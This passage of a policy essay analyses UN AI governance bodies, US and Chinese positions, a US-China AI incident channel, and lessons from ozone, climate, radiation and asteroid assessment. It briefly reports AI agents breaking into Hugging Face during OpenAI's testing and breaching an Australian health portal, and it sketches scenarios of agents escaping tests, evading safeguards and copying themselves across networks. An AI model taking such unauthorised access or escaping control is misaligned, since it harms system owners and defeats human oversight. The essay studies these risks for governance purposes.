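A few other governments have some leverage through the supply chain. The Panel listed three companies that each have at least 80 per cent of the world market for one step in making advanced AI chips. Nvidia, which designs the chips, is American, but TSMC, which manufactures them, is in East Asia, and ASML, which supplies the lithography machines, is in Europe. A government that blocked ASML's sales could slow the production of new chips. It could not switch off a cluster that was already running, so this leverage would help little in an emergency.

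Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it, so the two governments' consent is most useful before then. The Panel rated a developer's ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for a proprietary model and "almost none" for an open-weight model.

### The United States: from consensus to opposition

The US government supported international agreements on AI until 2025. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under President Joe Biden, the United States backed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. In 2025, the second Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

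Even so, the United States allowed the Assembly to adopt AI resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025. It could have demanded a vote and opposed the resolution, even alone. That same morning, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the US delegate demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

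Four weeks later, the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The next day, the United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue.

The Assembly voted on the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The vote formally concerned only the 40 names, but the US representative used it to object to the Panel's establishment "as currently constituted". Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia were among the 117 members that voted in favour, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, but 72 of the 193 members neither voted nor formally abstained.

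The United States cited its sovereignty and its wish for the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. It also complained that the Panel's selection had not been transparent. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

This objection is weak against the Panel as it exists. The Panel has no authority over AI, so the United States ceded none to it, and the Charter lets the Assembly commission studies on almost any subject of international cooperation. The objection would be stronger against a body that could send international inspectors into American laboratories, because the US government would have good reason to ask which other governments might learn what the inspectors saw.

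Kratsios set out the administration's case more fully in New Delhi the same month, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates. He accused the Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had left unrealised for decades. He also warned that centralised management in the name of safety makes AI more likely to be used for tyrannical control. Anyone who proposes a world regulator should take that warning seriously, because a body able to stop any AI project could also decide which countries may have the technology. But he argued instead that AI governance "must be local", and a local rule cannot protect people from a system run in another country.

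The administration still rejects an international authority over AI, but it has since shown some interest in narrower cooperation with governments it chooses. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov reported that he nevertheless saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and risks to physical infrastructure, though the administration had not yet decided how. A month later, a White House official attended the Dialogue in Geneva.

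### China's support and its limits

China has consistently supported UN work on AI. CSIS notes that China's AI governance plan of July 2025, published three days after the Trump administration's, treats the UN as the main forum. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation that same month, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. As host and founder, China would probably have more influence over the new organisation than it has over a UN meeting.

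China's support also serves its rivalry with the United States. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS reads as a reference to US export controls. He asked for norms and standards based on international consensus. Requiring consensus would reduce American influence and let China block any rule it disliked.

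Chinese institutions have been active in technical standards, where they can shape rules without a treaty. Stokel-Walker reported from Geneva that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads an effort at the UN's telecommunications agency to build an international testing system for large AI models. A Chinese-led group there is working on AI in robots and other physical machines. Such standards are voluntary for now, but this work could eventually affect catastrophic risk because the people who write a safety test decide which dangers it covers.

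None of this shows that China would accept an international owner of catastrophic AI risk. China can support the Panel and the Dialogue without opening its laboratories to inspectors or delaying a model. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China's representative asked the members to make capacity-building a "core issue", which would require nothing of Chinese developers. Many developing countries are also protective of their sovereignty. CSIS found that many governments stressed sovereignty when they spoke about the two bodies, so many countries besides the United States might resist a proposal for binding inspections.

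### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

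On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Such an exchange would cover one of the main ways to prevent loss of control. But Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

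The incident channel will need domestic rules before it can carry useful warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

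Unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, each of these governments has police, courts and technical agencies that could act on a warning. The announcement does not commit either government to using them. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

The channel also leaves out every other country. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. An alert between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia, and neither power has promised to pass such alerts on. A UN body could at least give all governments the same warning at the same time, if someone gave it the information.

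### What falls outside the non-military limit

The UN General Assembly limited both bodies to non-military matters. That limit is much harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model than to tanks or missiles, which only armed forces use.

The Assembly deals with military AI separately. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, after years in which only groups outside the UN had discussed it, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers everything from design and testing to sale and decommissioning, but excludes civilian AI. Together, the two resolutions would cover every AI system if every system were clearly civilian or military. But when a company builds a model for the public and later licenses it to an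 army, experts on each side could reasonably leave the difficult questions to the other. The military track has no owner of catastrophic risk either, since the Assembly only encouraged states to address the challenges and asked the Secretary-General for a report.

Some very similar disasters would fall on opposite sides of the line between the two subjects. The classification below is based on the wording of resolution 79/325, which the Assembly has not explained further.

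| Possible disaster | Could the Panel and the Dialogue consider it? |
|---|---|
| Criminals use a commercial model to shut down hospitals | Yes |
| An army's cyber unit uses the same model to shut down hospitals | No |
| A private group makes a dangerous virus with AI's help | Yes |
| A state's weapons programme makes the same virus | No |
| A company's agent escapes from a test and spreads through the internet | Yes |
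| A navy's agent escapes and spreads through civilian networks | Unclear, because the system is military but the damage is civilian |
| AI software misreads a radar signal and a government launches nuclear missiles | No |
| An army steals a company's model and removes its safeguards | Unclear; they could probably consider the theft but not the later military use |

It may not be clear at first which row applies. If a cyberattack cut off electricity in several countries, investigators might need months to establish whether criminals or soldiers were responsible. The Panel's members could start work on a brief and later learn that the subject was outside their mandate. A government could also try to keep a risky project away from the Panel by giving the project to its defence ministry.

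The exclusion of military AI limits the study of AI's abilities less than the study of how people use them. If researchers find that a commercial agent can evade its safeguards, an army with a similar agent can learn from the finding, even though the Panel is not allowed to mention the army. The exclusion may also have helped the Assembly reach consensus. CSIS sees it as a sign that states prefer to discuss military AI in security forums, where they can expect more control over what they disclose.

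The new US-China channel might handle some military incidents. Neither announcement's description of it limits it to civilian AI. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command-and-control systems, both countries' leaders should hear of it quickly. If that became the practice, the two governments would have a procedure for one of the worst possible accidents, which the Panel and the Dialogue could not discuss.

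### Legitimacy before consent

Supporters of the two bodies can accept all of this and still argue that the UN should not wait for powerful states to agree. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described the Geneva meeting as the first at which all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. If Washington and Beijing wrote a rule by themselves, it would suit their interests, and other countries would have little reason to follow it. Those countries might accept a rule more readily if they had helped to write it, which would matter if AI development later spread to more countries.

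Governments also change their minds. The United States led an Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, rejected global governance in 2025 and agreed to an incident channel with its main rival in 2026. A serious accident could change its position again within weeks. If other countries had already agreed on what counts as an incident and whom to notify, the two powers could adopt those terms instead of drafting their own during a crisis.

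Companies may engage before their governments do. Microsoft and Meta took part in the Dialogue's launch, which the US government avoided. Stokel-Walker reported that in July 2026 executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN initiative in which neither the US nor the Chinese government takes part. CSIS thinks such companies are partly looking for business and a better reputation. Those motives could be useful, because a company that wants foreign customers has a reason to listen to foreign governments.

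Kratsios told the summit in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. If those users' governments agreed on conditions for selling AI, such as independent tests and incident reports, a company would find it expensive to refuse. The Dialogue is an obvious place to work out these conditions, and each government could then put them into its own law without American or Chinese permission.

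This is the best practical argument for starting without the two powers, but it depends on many governments being willing to risk losing access to products they want. Helberg has already told Europeans that their rules are pushing American companies away and leaving Europe behind technologically. Conditions on sale also apply only when a company wants to sell something. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing, when no foreign government could have stopped them by blocking sales.

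## How assessment has led to action in other fields

The Panel cannot stop a developer or instruct a government. The scientists who assess the ozone layer have no such power either, but governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying it. Experts on climate change, radiation and asteroids also can only advise, and governments' responses to them have varied widely. The response depends partly on who has to receive the experts' findings and what that recipient must then do.

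### The ozone layer

The ozone layer shields people, animals and crops from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers once made refrigerators, spray cans and foams with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which break down this layer. In September 1987 governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a treaty that limits how much of these chemicals each country may produce and use.

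Under Article 6, the parties (the countries that have joined) must review the controls at least every four years, using current scientific, technical and economic knowledge. At least a year before each review they must convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report. The experts cannot set limits, but they know who will receive their report and roughly when, and the parties are legally required to carry out the review.

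The parties can then tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. The secretariat must send them the proposal at least six months before they meet. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, even one that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. States usually accept new international duties one at a time, but by joining this treaty they accepted in advance some duties they might later dislike, although they kept the right to leave.

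At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few large economies could block a cut. In 1990 the parties replaced that condition with the two separate majorities, in an amendment published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

The parties also quickly began tightening the limits. The original treaty had required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London on 29 June 1990, the parties adopted deeper cuts, based on the experts' assessments, that took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). After further decisions, the limit fell to a quarter of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Developing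 countries had until 2010. Richer countries paid their extra compliance costs through a fund that had provided over $3 billion by 2014, according to UNEP.

Each party to the Montreal Protocol must report every year how much of each controlled substance it produces, imports and exports. Scientists can check these reports by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 such measurements showed that someone was making one of the banned CFCs again, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China.

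The majority vote does not extend to new chemicals. Adding one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties adopted an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization.

Every country has now joined the original treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reported that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The 2022 assessment estimated that full recovery there will take until about 2066. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) explained that unusual weather made that year's hole so large. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, said it could have been one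 to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

AI moves too fast for the timetable of the ozone assessments. In 2024, the ozone experts circulated a discussion paper for an assessment whose full report they planned to submit on 31 December 2026, according to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. At the rates of progress that the AI Panel cited, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would grow to about 11 to 64 times its starting value in two years.

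AI also differs from CFCs in the available evidence and the remedy. A CFC molecule does the same damage wherever it escapes, and chemists can detect it in a flask of air, but nobody outside a company can find out in this way what its unreleased model can do. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas a developer that gave up its most capable model would have nothing equally profitable to sell instead.

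### Climate change

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its member governments approve text line by line, which slows the reports but makes them harder to disown, because a minister can hardly dismiss as activism a sentence that her own delegation accepted.

Approving the science does not oblige a government to cut emissions. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and must announce a new one every five years. It must take domestic measures aimed at meeting the target, but it has no duty to meet it. Since 2023 the parties have also had to take stock of their collective progress every five years, using the IPCC's reports among other evidence. They can conclude that the targets are far too weak in total, but they cannot vote to tighten any country's target.

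The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, in 2020 and 2026.

Governments may resist even a report they requested. In 2015 they invited the IPCC to study warming of 1.5 °C. When they met in Poland in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the resulting report. The British government, by contrast, asked its climate advisers what the report implied, and in 2019 it made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. The same assessment thus led to action where a government wanted to use it and had a domestic procedure for doing so.

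Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. They might have grown faster without the IPCC, but its warnings have not been enough to stop them from rising. Almost every business and household used fossil fuels, and for most of that period the alternatives cost more.

AI is an easier problem than climate change in one respect, because a handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas billions of people burn fuel. But climate change is easier to measure independently, since scientists can record temperatures without oil companies' help and governments can estimate emissions from records of fuel sales. Warming also builds up over decades, so countries that set weak targets in one round can set stronger ones in the next, whereas people who had permanently lost control of an AI system would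 have no later chance to correct the mistake.

### Radiation

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is the assessment body most like the AI Panel. The General Assembly created it in December 1955, while fallout from nuclear bomb tests was spreading around the world. The Committee reviews existing data and reports to the Assembly, but does not set radiation limits. Some governments supported it partly because they hoped a study would relieve the pressure to stop testing immediately.

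The study did not hold off a test ban for long. The Committee published major reports in 1958 and 1962, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The scientists' work was only part of the reason, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened the leaders into negotiating. France and China did not join the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

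The Committee's more routine influence works through other bodies. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent group of specialists, uses the Committee's estimates when it recommends dose limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency and other organisations turn the recommendations into safety standards, and national governments decide what becomes law.

One revision took twelve years to pass along this chain. In 1988 the Committee raised its estimates of cancer risk, after researchers corrected the data on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1990 the Commission lowered its recommended limit on workers' radiation dose from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20. New international standards and a European directive followed in 1996. The directive gave member states until May 2000 to comply, while the United States kept its limit of 50.

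The bodies in the chain did not have to obey the Committee. They used its estimates because every regulator of hospitals and power stations needs a figure for the risk of a given dose of radiation, and few countries could produce a good one alone. When people need an assessment to do their jobs, that need can partly replace a formal duty to respond to it.

An AI regulator would need the same thing, but scientists cannot yet provide it. The sievert lets people compare the risk from an X-ray with the risk from a reactor. No such unit exists for a model's tendency to escape control, and there is no group of past victims to study. A safety test for AI may also be useless within a year, whereas a radiation dose that was dangerous in 1990 is just as dangerous today.

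Secrecy hindered the study of fallout less than it hinders the study of AI. The nuclear powers hid their bomb designs, but fallout spread around the world, and any country with a detector could measure it. A dangerous AI model, however, may leave no trace outside its developer's computers until it causes harm.

### The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4

Two groups advise the world on asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and other institutions that track them. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together 20 space agencies, according to the Global Challenges Foundation, to prepare ways of deflecting one. Both groups began work in 2014 on a UN team's recommendation, and neither can order a launch.

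They agreed beforehand when each should act. The criteria appear in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017):

- IAWN issues a warning when the chance of impact exceeds 1 per cent and the object is more than 10 metres across.
- SMPAG should start planning space missions when the chance exceeds 1 per cent, the object is more than 50 metres across and the impact could come within 50 years.
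- Preparations on the ground should begin when the chance exceeds 10 per cent, the object is more than 20 metres across and the impact could come within 20 years.

The two groups chose 1 per cent as a compromise between frightening people needlessly and warning them too late. They set the 20-metre limit after an object about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, with surprisingly severe effects.

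In January 2025, an asteroid crossed the warning threshold for the first time. A telescope in Chile had reported it a month earlier, and astronomers calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Chance of impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Not yet known | The telescope in Chile reports 2024 YR4 |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | The estimate passes the 1% threshold |
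| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first formal warning |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG decides that it is too early for immediate action |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG decides that it is premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate reaches its peak |
| 21 February | Below 1% | The estimate falls back under the threshold |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

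IAWN addressed the warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), to SMPAG's chair and a named post in the UN's space office. The warning put the asteroid's likely size at 40 to 90 metres, enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. It also described the strip where an impact could occur, from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The UN office then sent the information to national delegations, according to the minutes of a steering committee meeting (IAWN, 2025).

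The estimated chance of impact could rise without the asteroid changing course, because new observations narrowed the range of places it might pass through. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it, and that every crossing point is equally likely. The chance of impact is about 1 per cent. If new observations rule out two thirds of the line but not the part with the Earth on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. If later observations rule out the Earth's part as well, it drops to zero. IAWN had explained in its warning that the figure might climb to a few tens of per cent but would more probably fall.

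On 4 February the committee also decided that it would next notify the UN if the chance of impact rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view around April. Officials therefore did not have to debate, with reporters waiting, whether to announce each new figure. IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) under the second rule, because the chance had fallen below 1 per cent.

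The mission threshold was harder to apply because the asteroid's estimated size ranged from below 50 metres to above it. SMPAG met anyway, two days after the warning. The James Webb Space Telescope did not measure the asteroid until 26 March, a month after the danger had passed. IAWN's *2024 YR4* gives the measured size as about 60 metres.

### Who would have deflected it?

The alert tested how a warning is delivered, but not the response to it. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) described what the public saw as "the activation of a plan to make a plan", and noted that several countries have relevant technology but none has a clear mandate to use it. According to SMPAG's own work plan, no nation seems willing to take on the responsibility.

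Under existing law, a state takes less legal risk by warning of an asteroid impact than by trying to prevent one. SMPAG's legal working group found that a state which issues a careful forecast in good faith is not liable under international law if the forecast proves wrong (SMPAG, 2021). But if a state tried to deflect an asteroid and moved the impact from one country to another, it would probably have to compensate the second country, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The group found no duty to help other states in any particular way. A government that could save a distant city might therefore avoid a large legal risk by doing nothing.

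Nuclear explosives may be the only way to deal with a large object heading for Earth at short notice, but the 1963 treaty that banned atmospheric tests also prohibits nuclear explosions in space for any purpose. Only the UN Security Council could authorise an exception or require states to act.

In September 2022 NASA showed that deflection is possible when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. But choosing where to push a threatening asteroid would set countries against each other, because people along its path would face different risks. Kendal and colleagues propose settling some of these questions beforehand in an agreement that combines enforceable duties with room for case-by-case decisions.

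AI differs most from asteroids in who holds the evidence. Observatories around the world sent in measurements of 2024 YR4, and three centres calculated its orbit and compared their results. The conference paper *2024 YR4* describes how amateurs helped until the asteroid became too faint for most of their telescopes. No company owned it or profited from it, and it could not change its behaviour when observed. The astronomers also had almost eight years before the possible impact. They could estimate its probability from well-understood physics, whereas nobody can calculate the chance that a particular AI agent will escape control.

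### Features that link assessment to action

| Feature | Ozone | Climate | Radiation | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The treaty's parties | The IPCC's member governments | The General Assembly and, in practice, those who write standards | SMPAG and the UN's space office |
| Duty to respond | Review the shared limits | Announce a national target | None | SMPAG should plan, but no state has to launch |
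| Preset trigger | At least every four years | Every five years | None | Probability, size and time to impact |
| Affordable remedy | Yes, with help from a fund | Only recently, and not for every use | Usually | One successful test |
| Agreement among those who cause the harm | Yes | Partial | On most civilian uses and, later, on atmospheric tests | Nobody causes it |

A named recipient is the easiest of these features to provide, and it can achieve a lot. Within days, the asteroid alert had brought a calculation by astronomers to governments that had no telescopes of their own. But delivering a warning to the right people is not enough by itself. Every government in the IPCC receives its reports, and emissions have still risen.

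What the recipient of an assessment has to do in response matters more, and this can range from changing a binding rule to filing a document. The ozone and climate treaties both require regular reviews based on science. Parties to the ozone treaty decide together on a limit that applies to all of them, but a country can meet its obligation under the climate treaty by announcing a weak target.

A trigger based on a date makes governments return to a subject even when no one is alarmed. One based on a measurement lets them react between meetings, and it protects the people who give the warning, since they can point to a rule that everyone accepted beforehand. IAWN took two days to go from the threshold to a formal notice. For AI, a measured trigger would have to be an observable event or test result, not a probability of disaster, because it must be something people can measure.

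A sceptic could argue that these duties and deadlines matter little, because they reflect agreement among governments rather than cause it. On this view, governments accepted strict ozone rules because CFCs were cheap to replace, and would have replaced them under almost any treaty. They refused similar rules on climate because fossil fuels were not cheap to replace.

This is largely true, but the ozone treaty itself helped make the remedy affordable. In 1987 governments were willing only to halve their use of CFCs. They agreed to end it after further assessments, which the treaty had required them to commission. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had met in London in 1990 and created the fund to pay for the remedy. The treaty's procedure gave the parties regular occasions to strike such bargains and a way to make them binding at once.

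Procedure cannot replace the consent of those who cause the harm. Kyoto's targets were binding, but the United States stayed out. The four cases also do not prove a general rule, especially since they leave out disappointing bodies such as the UN Forum on Forests. But they suggest why powerful states sometimes consent. In 1963, the nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests on terms that let them keep testing underground, so they could stop spreading fallout and still develop new weapons.

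## Whether warning without power diffuses responsibility

The ozone experts' advice led to action because governments had bound themselves to review it. Nobody has a comparable duty to respond to the Panel's reports or to follow up on what delegates say at the Dialogue. Critics charge that the two bodies therefore leave responsibility diffused, meaning that many governments and companies could act on catastrophic AI risk but none clearly has to, so each may leave it to the others. A much more serious charge is that the bodies diffuse responsibility further, in which case the world would be safer if the General Assembly had never created them.

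These charges call for different remedies. If the bodies merely leave responsibility diffused, governments can add what is missing. If they diffuse it further, more money for the Panel or more days for the Dialogue would worsen the problem by strengthening the false impression that someone is in charge.

### The argument in four steps

The more serious charge rests on four premises:

1. Preventing a catastrophe requires someone who is able to act, for example by stopping a release or shutting down a system.
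2. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can do this.
3. Their existence lets those who can act do less, or shift the blame.
4. Nobody else has a duty to step in.

It is hard to dispute that prevention requires someone able to act, but it also requires other things, including warning. A mayor who can order an evacuation still needs a forecast, so a weather service with no power over anyone can save lives. If lacking power were enough to fault the Panel, it would be enough to fault weather services too.

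The Panel and the Dialogue cannot stop a release. Some of the people in them, such as ministers, have more power than the bodies do, but they already had it before the UN appointed or invited them. At most, the UN has given them a title that may make others more willing to listen.

California's law and the EU's code of practice both place duties on developers, so the claim that nobody else has a duty to step in is too strong. The claim is true where such rules don't apply, but it was also true there before August 2025. The UN's own advisory body described a global governance deficit a year before either institution existed. This gap therefore supports the milder charge, but it supports the more serious one only if the two bodies have widened the gap or discouraged someone who would have closed it.

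Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the existence of the Panel and the Dialogue changes what others do. Nobody can observe 2026 without them, so the evidence has to be indirect. Some of it comes from experiments on why people fail to help in an emergency.

### Bystanders on an intercom

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) made the phrase "diffusion of responsibility" well known. Darley and Latané tested whether people are slower to help when they believe that others could. Each participant, a psychology student at New York University, sat alone in a room and used an intercom to discuss the problems of college life with what seemed to be other students. The other voices were all recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went silent.

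The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening. Of the students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85 per cent left the room to report it before the man's microphone cut out, about two minutes after he had begun to speak. That fell to 62 per cent with one other supposed listener and 31 per cent with four. The average time before a student reported the seizure rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. Everyone who thought no one else was listening reported it within six minutes, but more than a third of those in the largest group had still not done so when the researchers stopped waiting at that point.

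Darley and Latané suggested three reasons. A lone witness bears the whole responsibility for helping, whereas a group shares it. The group also shares any blame for doing nothing. And since the intercom carried only one voice at a time, each student could imagine that someone else was already getting help. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Students in the larger groups said they had known others were there but that it had made no difference to them. If governments behave the same way, their officials may sincerely deny that the presence of other governments affects what they do.

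For the victim, more bystanders also mean more people who might help. If each of five bystanders independently has a 31 per cent chance of reporting the seizure before the microphone cuts out, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single bystander. The harm came from the delay. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one bystander had about an even chance of having received help, while a victim with five had none. A short delay may not matter when an assessment concerns the slow effects of AI on jobs, but it could matter a great deal if an AI agent were copying itself onto other computers.

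Two details of the experiment bear on the Panel and the Dialogue. The researchers kept the experimenter off the intercom because the students would have regarded him as the person responsible. A government that thought the UN was in charge would have a similar reason not to act. In another version, five students each believed that the only other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five reported the seizure, about as quickly as students who thought the other listener had no medical experience. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result doesn't support the idea that people hold back because an expert is present.

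Unlike the students, governments can also find out what the others are doing. If delegates at the Dialogue learn that no country has tested a particular model, none of them can assume that someone has. The meeting could have the opposite effect if every delegation described its concern about AI safety and none said what it had done.

The 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted this research. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the killing and that none had called the police. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) says later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, which is a reason to be wary of neat stories of collective failure. The paper also notes that Latané and Darley found the same reluctance when the bystanders were in danger themselves. This is closer to the position of governments, whose own citizens would suffer in a catastrophe.

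### The volunteer's dilemma

A student who reported a seizure risked little more than embarrassment, but a government that restricts a profitable industry bears a real loss while others share the benefit. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described this kind of problem as a game and linked it to Darley and Latané's findings.

In the game, n players each decide, without consulting the others, whether to act. If at least one acts, everyone gains b; otherwise, nobody gains anything. Anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. A player would therefore act if sure that nobody else would, because b − c is greater than zero, but would rather not act if sure that someone else would, and so keep the full b.

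If the players could agree beforehand on who should act, that player would do so and the others could safely wait. Without such an agreement, and with identical players, game theorists look for a probability p of acting at which each player does equally well either way. Acting always gives b − c. Waiting gives b if at least one of the other n − 1 players acts, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1). The two are equal when

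(1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b.

Each player therefore does nothing with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that all n do nothing is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a fifth of what it brings each player, c/b is 0.2 and the results are as follows:

| Number of players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 40 | 4% | 19% |
| 193 | 0.8% | 20% |

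A larger group contains more possible volunteers, but each becomes so much more reluctant that the group does worse.

The game can also model the more serious charge against the UN bodies. Suppose that only two governments could stop a dangerous project, again with c/b at 0.2. Each acts with a probability of 80 per cent, and the chance that neither does is 4 per cent. Now suppose that both mistakenly count the UN as a third player who might step in. The probability that each acts falls to 55 per cent, and the chance that neither does rises to 20 per cent. This mistake alone makes the project five times as likely to go ahead.

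The Panel could also make action more likely. A government that can cite an independent scientific report may find it easier to justify a restriction to voters and companies. If this halved the cost of acting, and neither government expected the Panel itself to act, the chance that neither government would act would fall from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

Which effect is stronger depends on what governments believe. The United States and China, which could do the most, are unlikely to think the UN will stop a dangerous model for them. American officials have attacked the idea of international control of AI, and both countries took part in negotiating resolution 79/325. A small country with no AI specialists is more likely to overestimate the UN's powers, but its mistake would usually do less harm because it could not have stopped the project anyway.

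In experiments, large groups have produced a volunteer more often than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, tested groups of two to 12 people. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but according to Kopányi-Peuker the chance that a group had at least one volunteer went up. In her own experiment, 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played the game once, in groups of three to about 100. The benefit was 10 euros and the cost of volunteering was either 5 or 8 euros. In the group of about 100 with the lower cost, the theory predicted that fewer than 1 per cent would volunteer, but 21 per cent did. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, compared with 67 per cent of the groups of three at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher cost. Her results for very large groups are tentative because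 she had only one group of about 100 at each cost, but they still count against the claim that a problem shared among 193 states must go unsolved.

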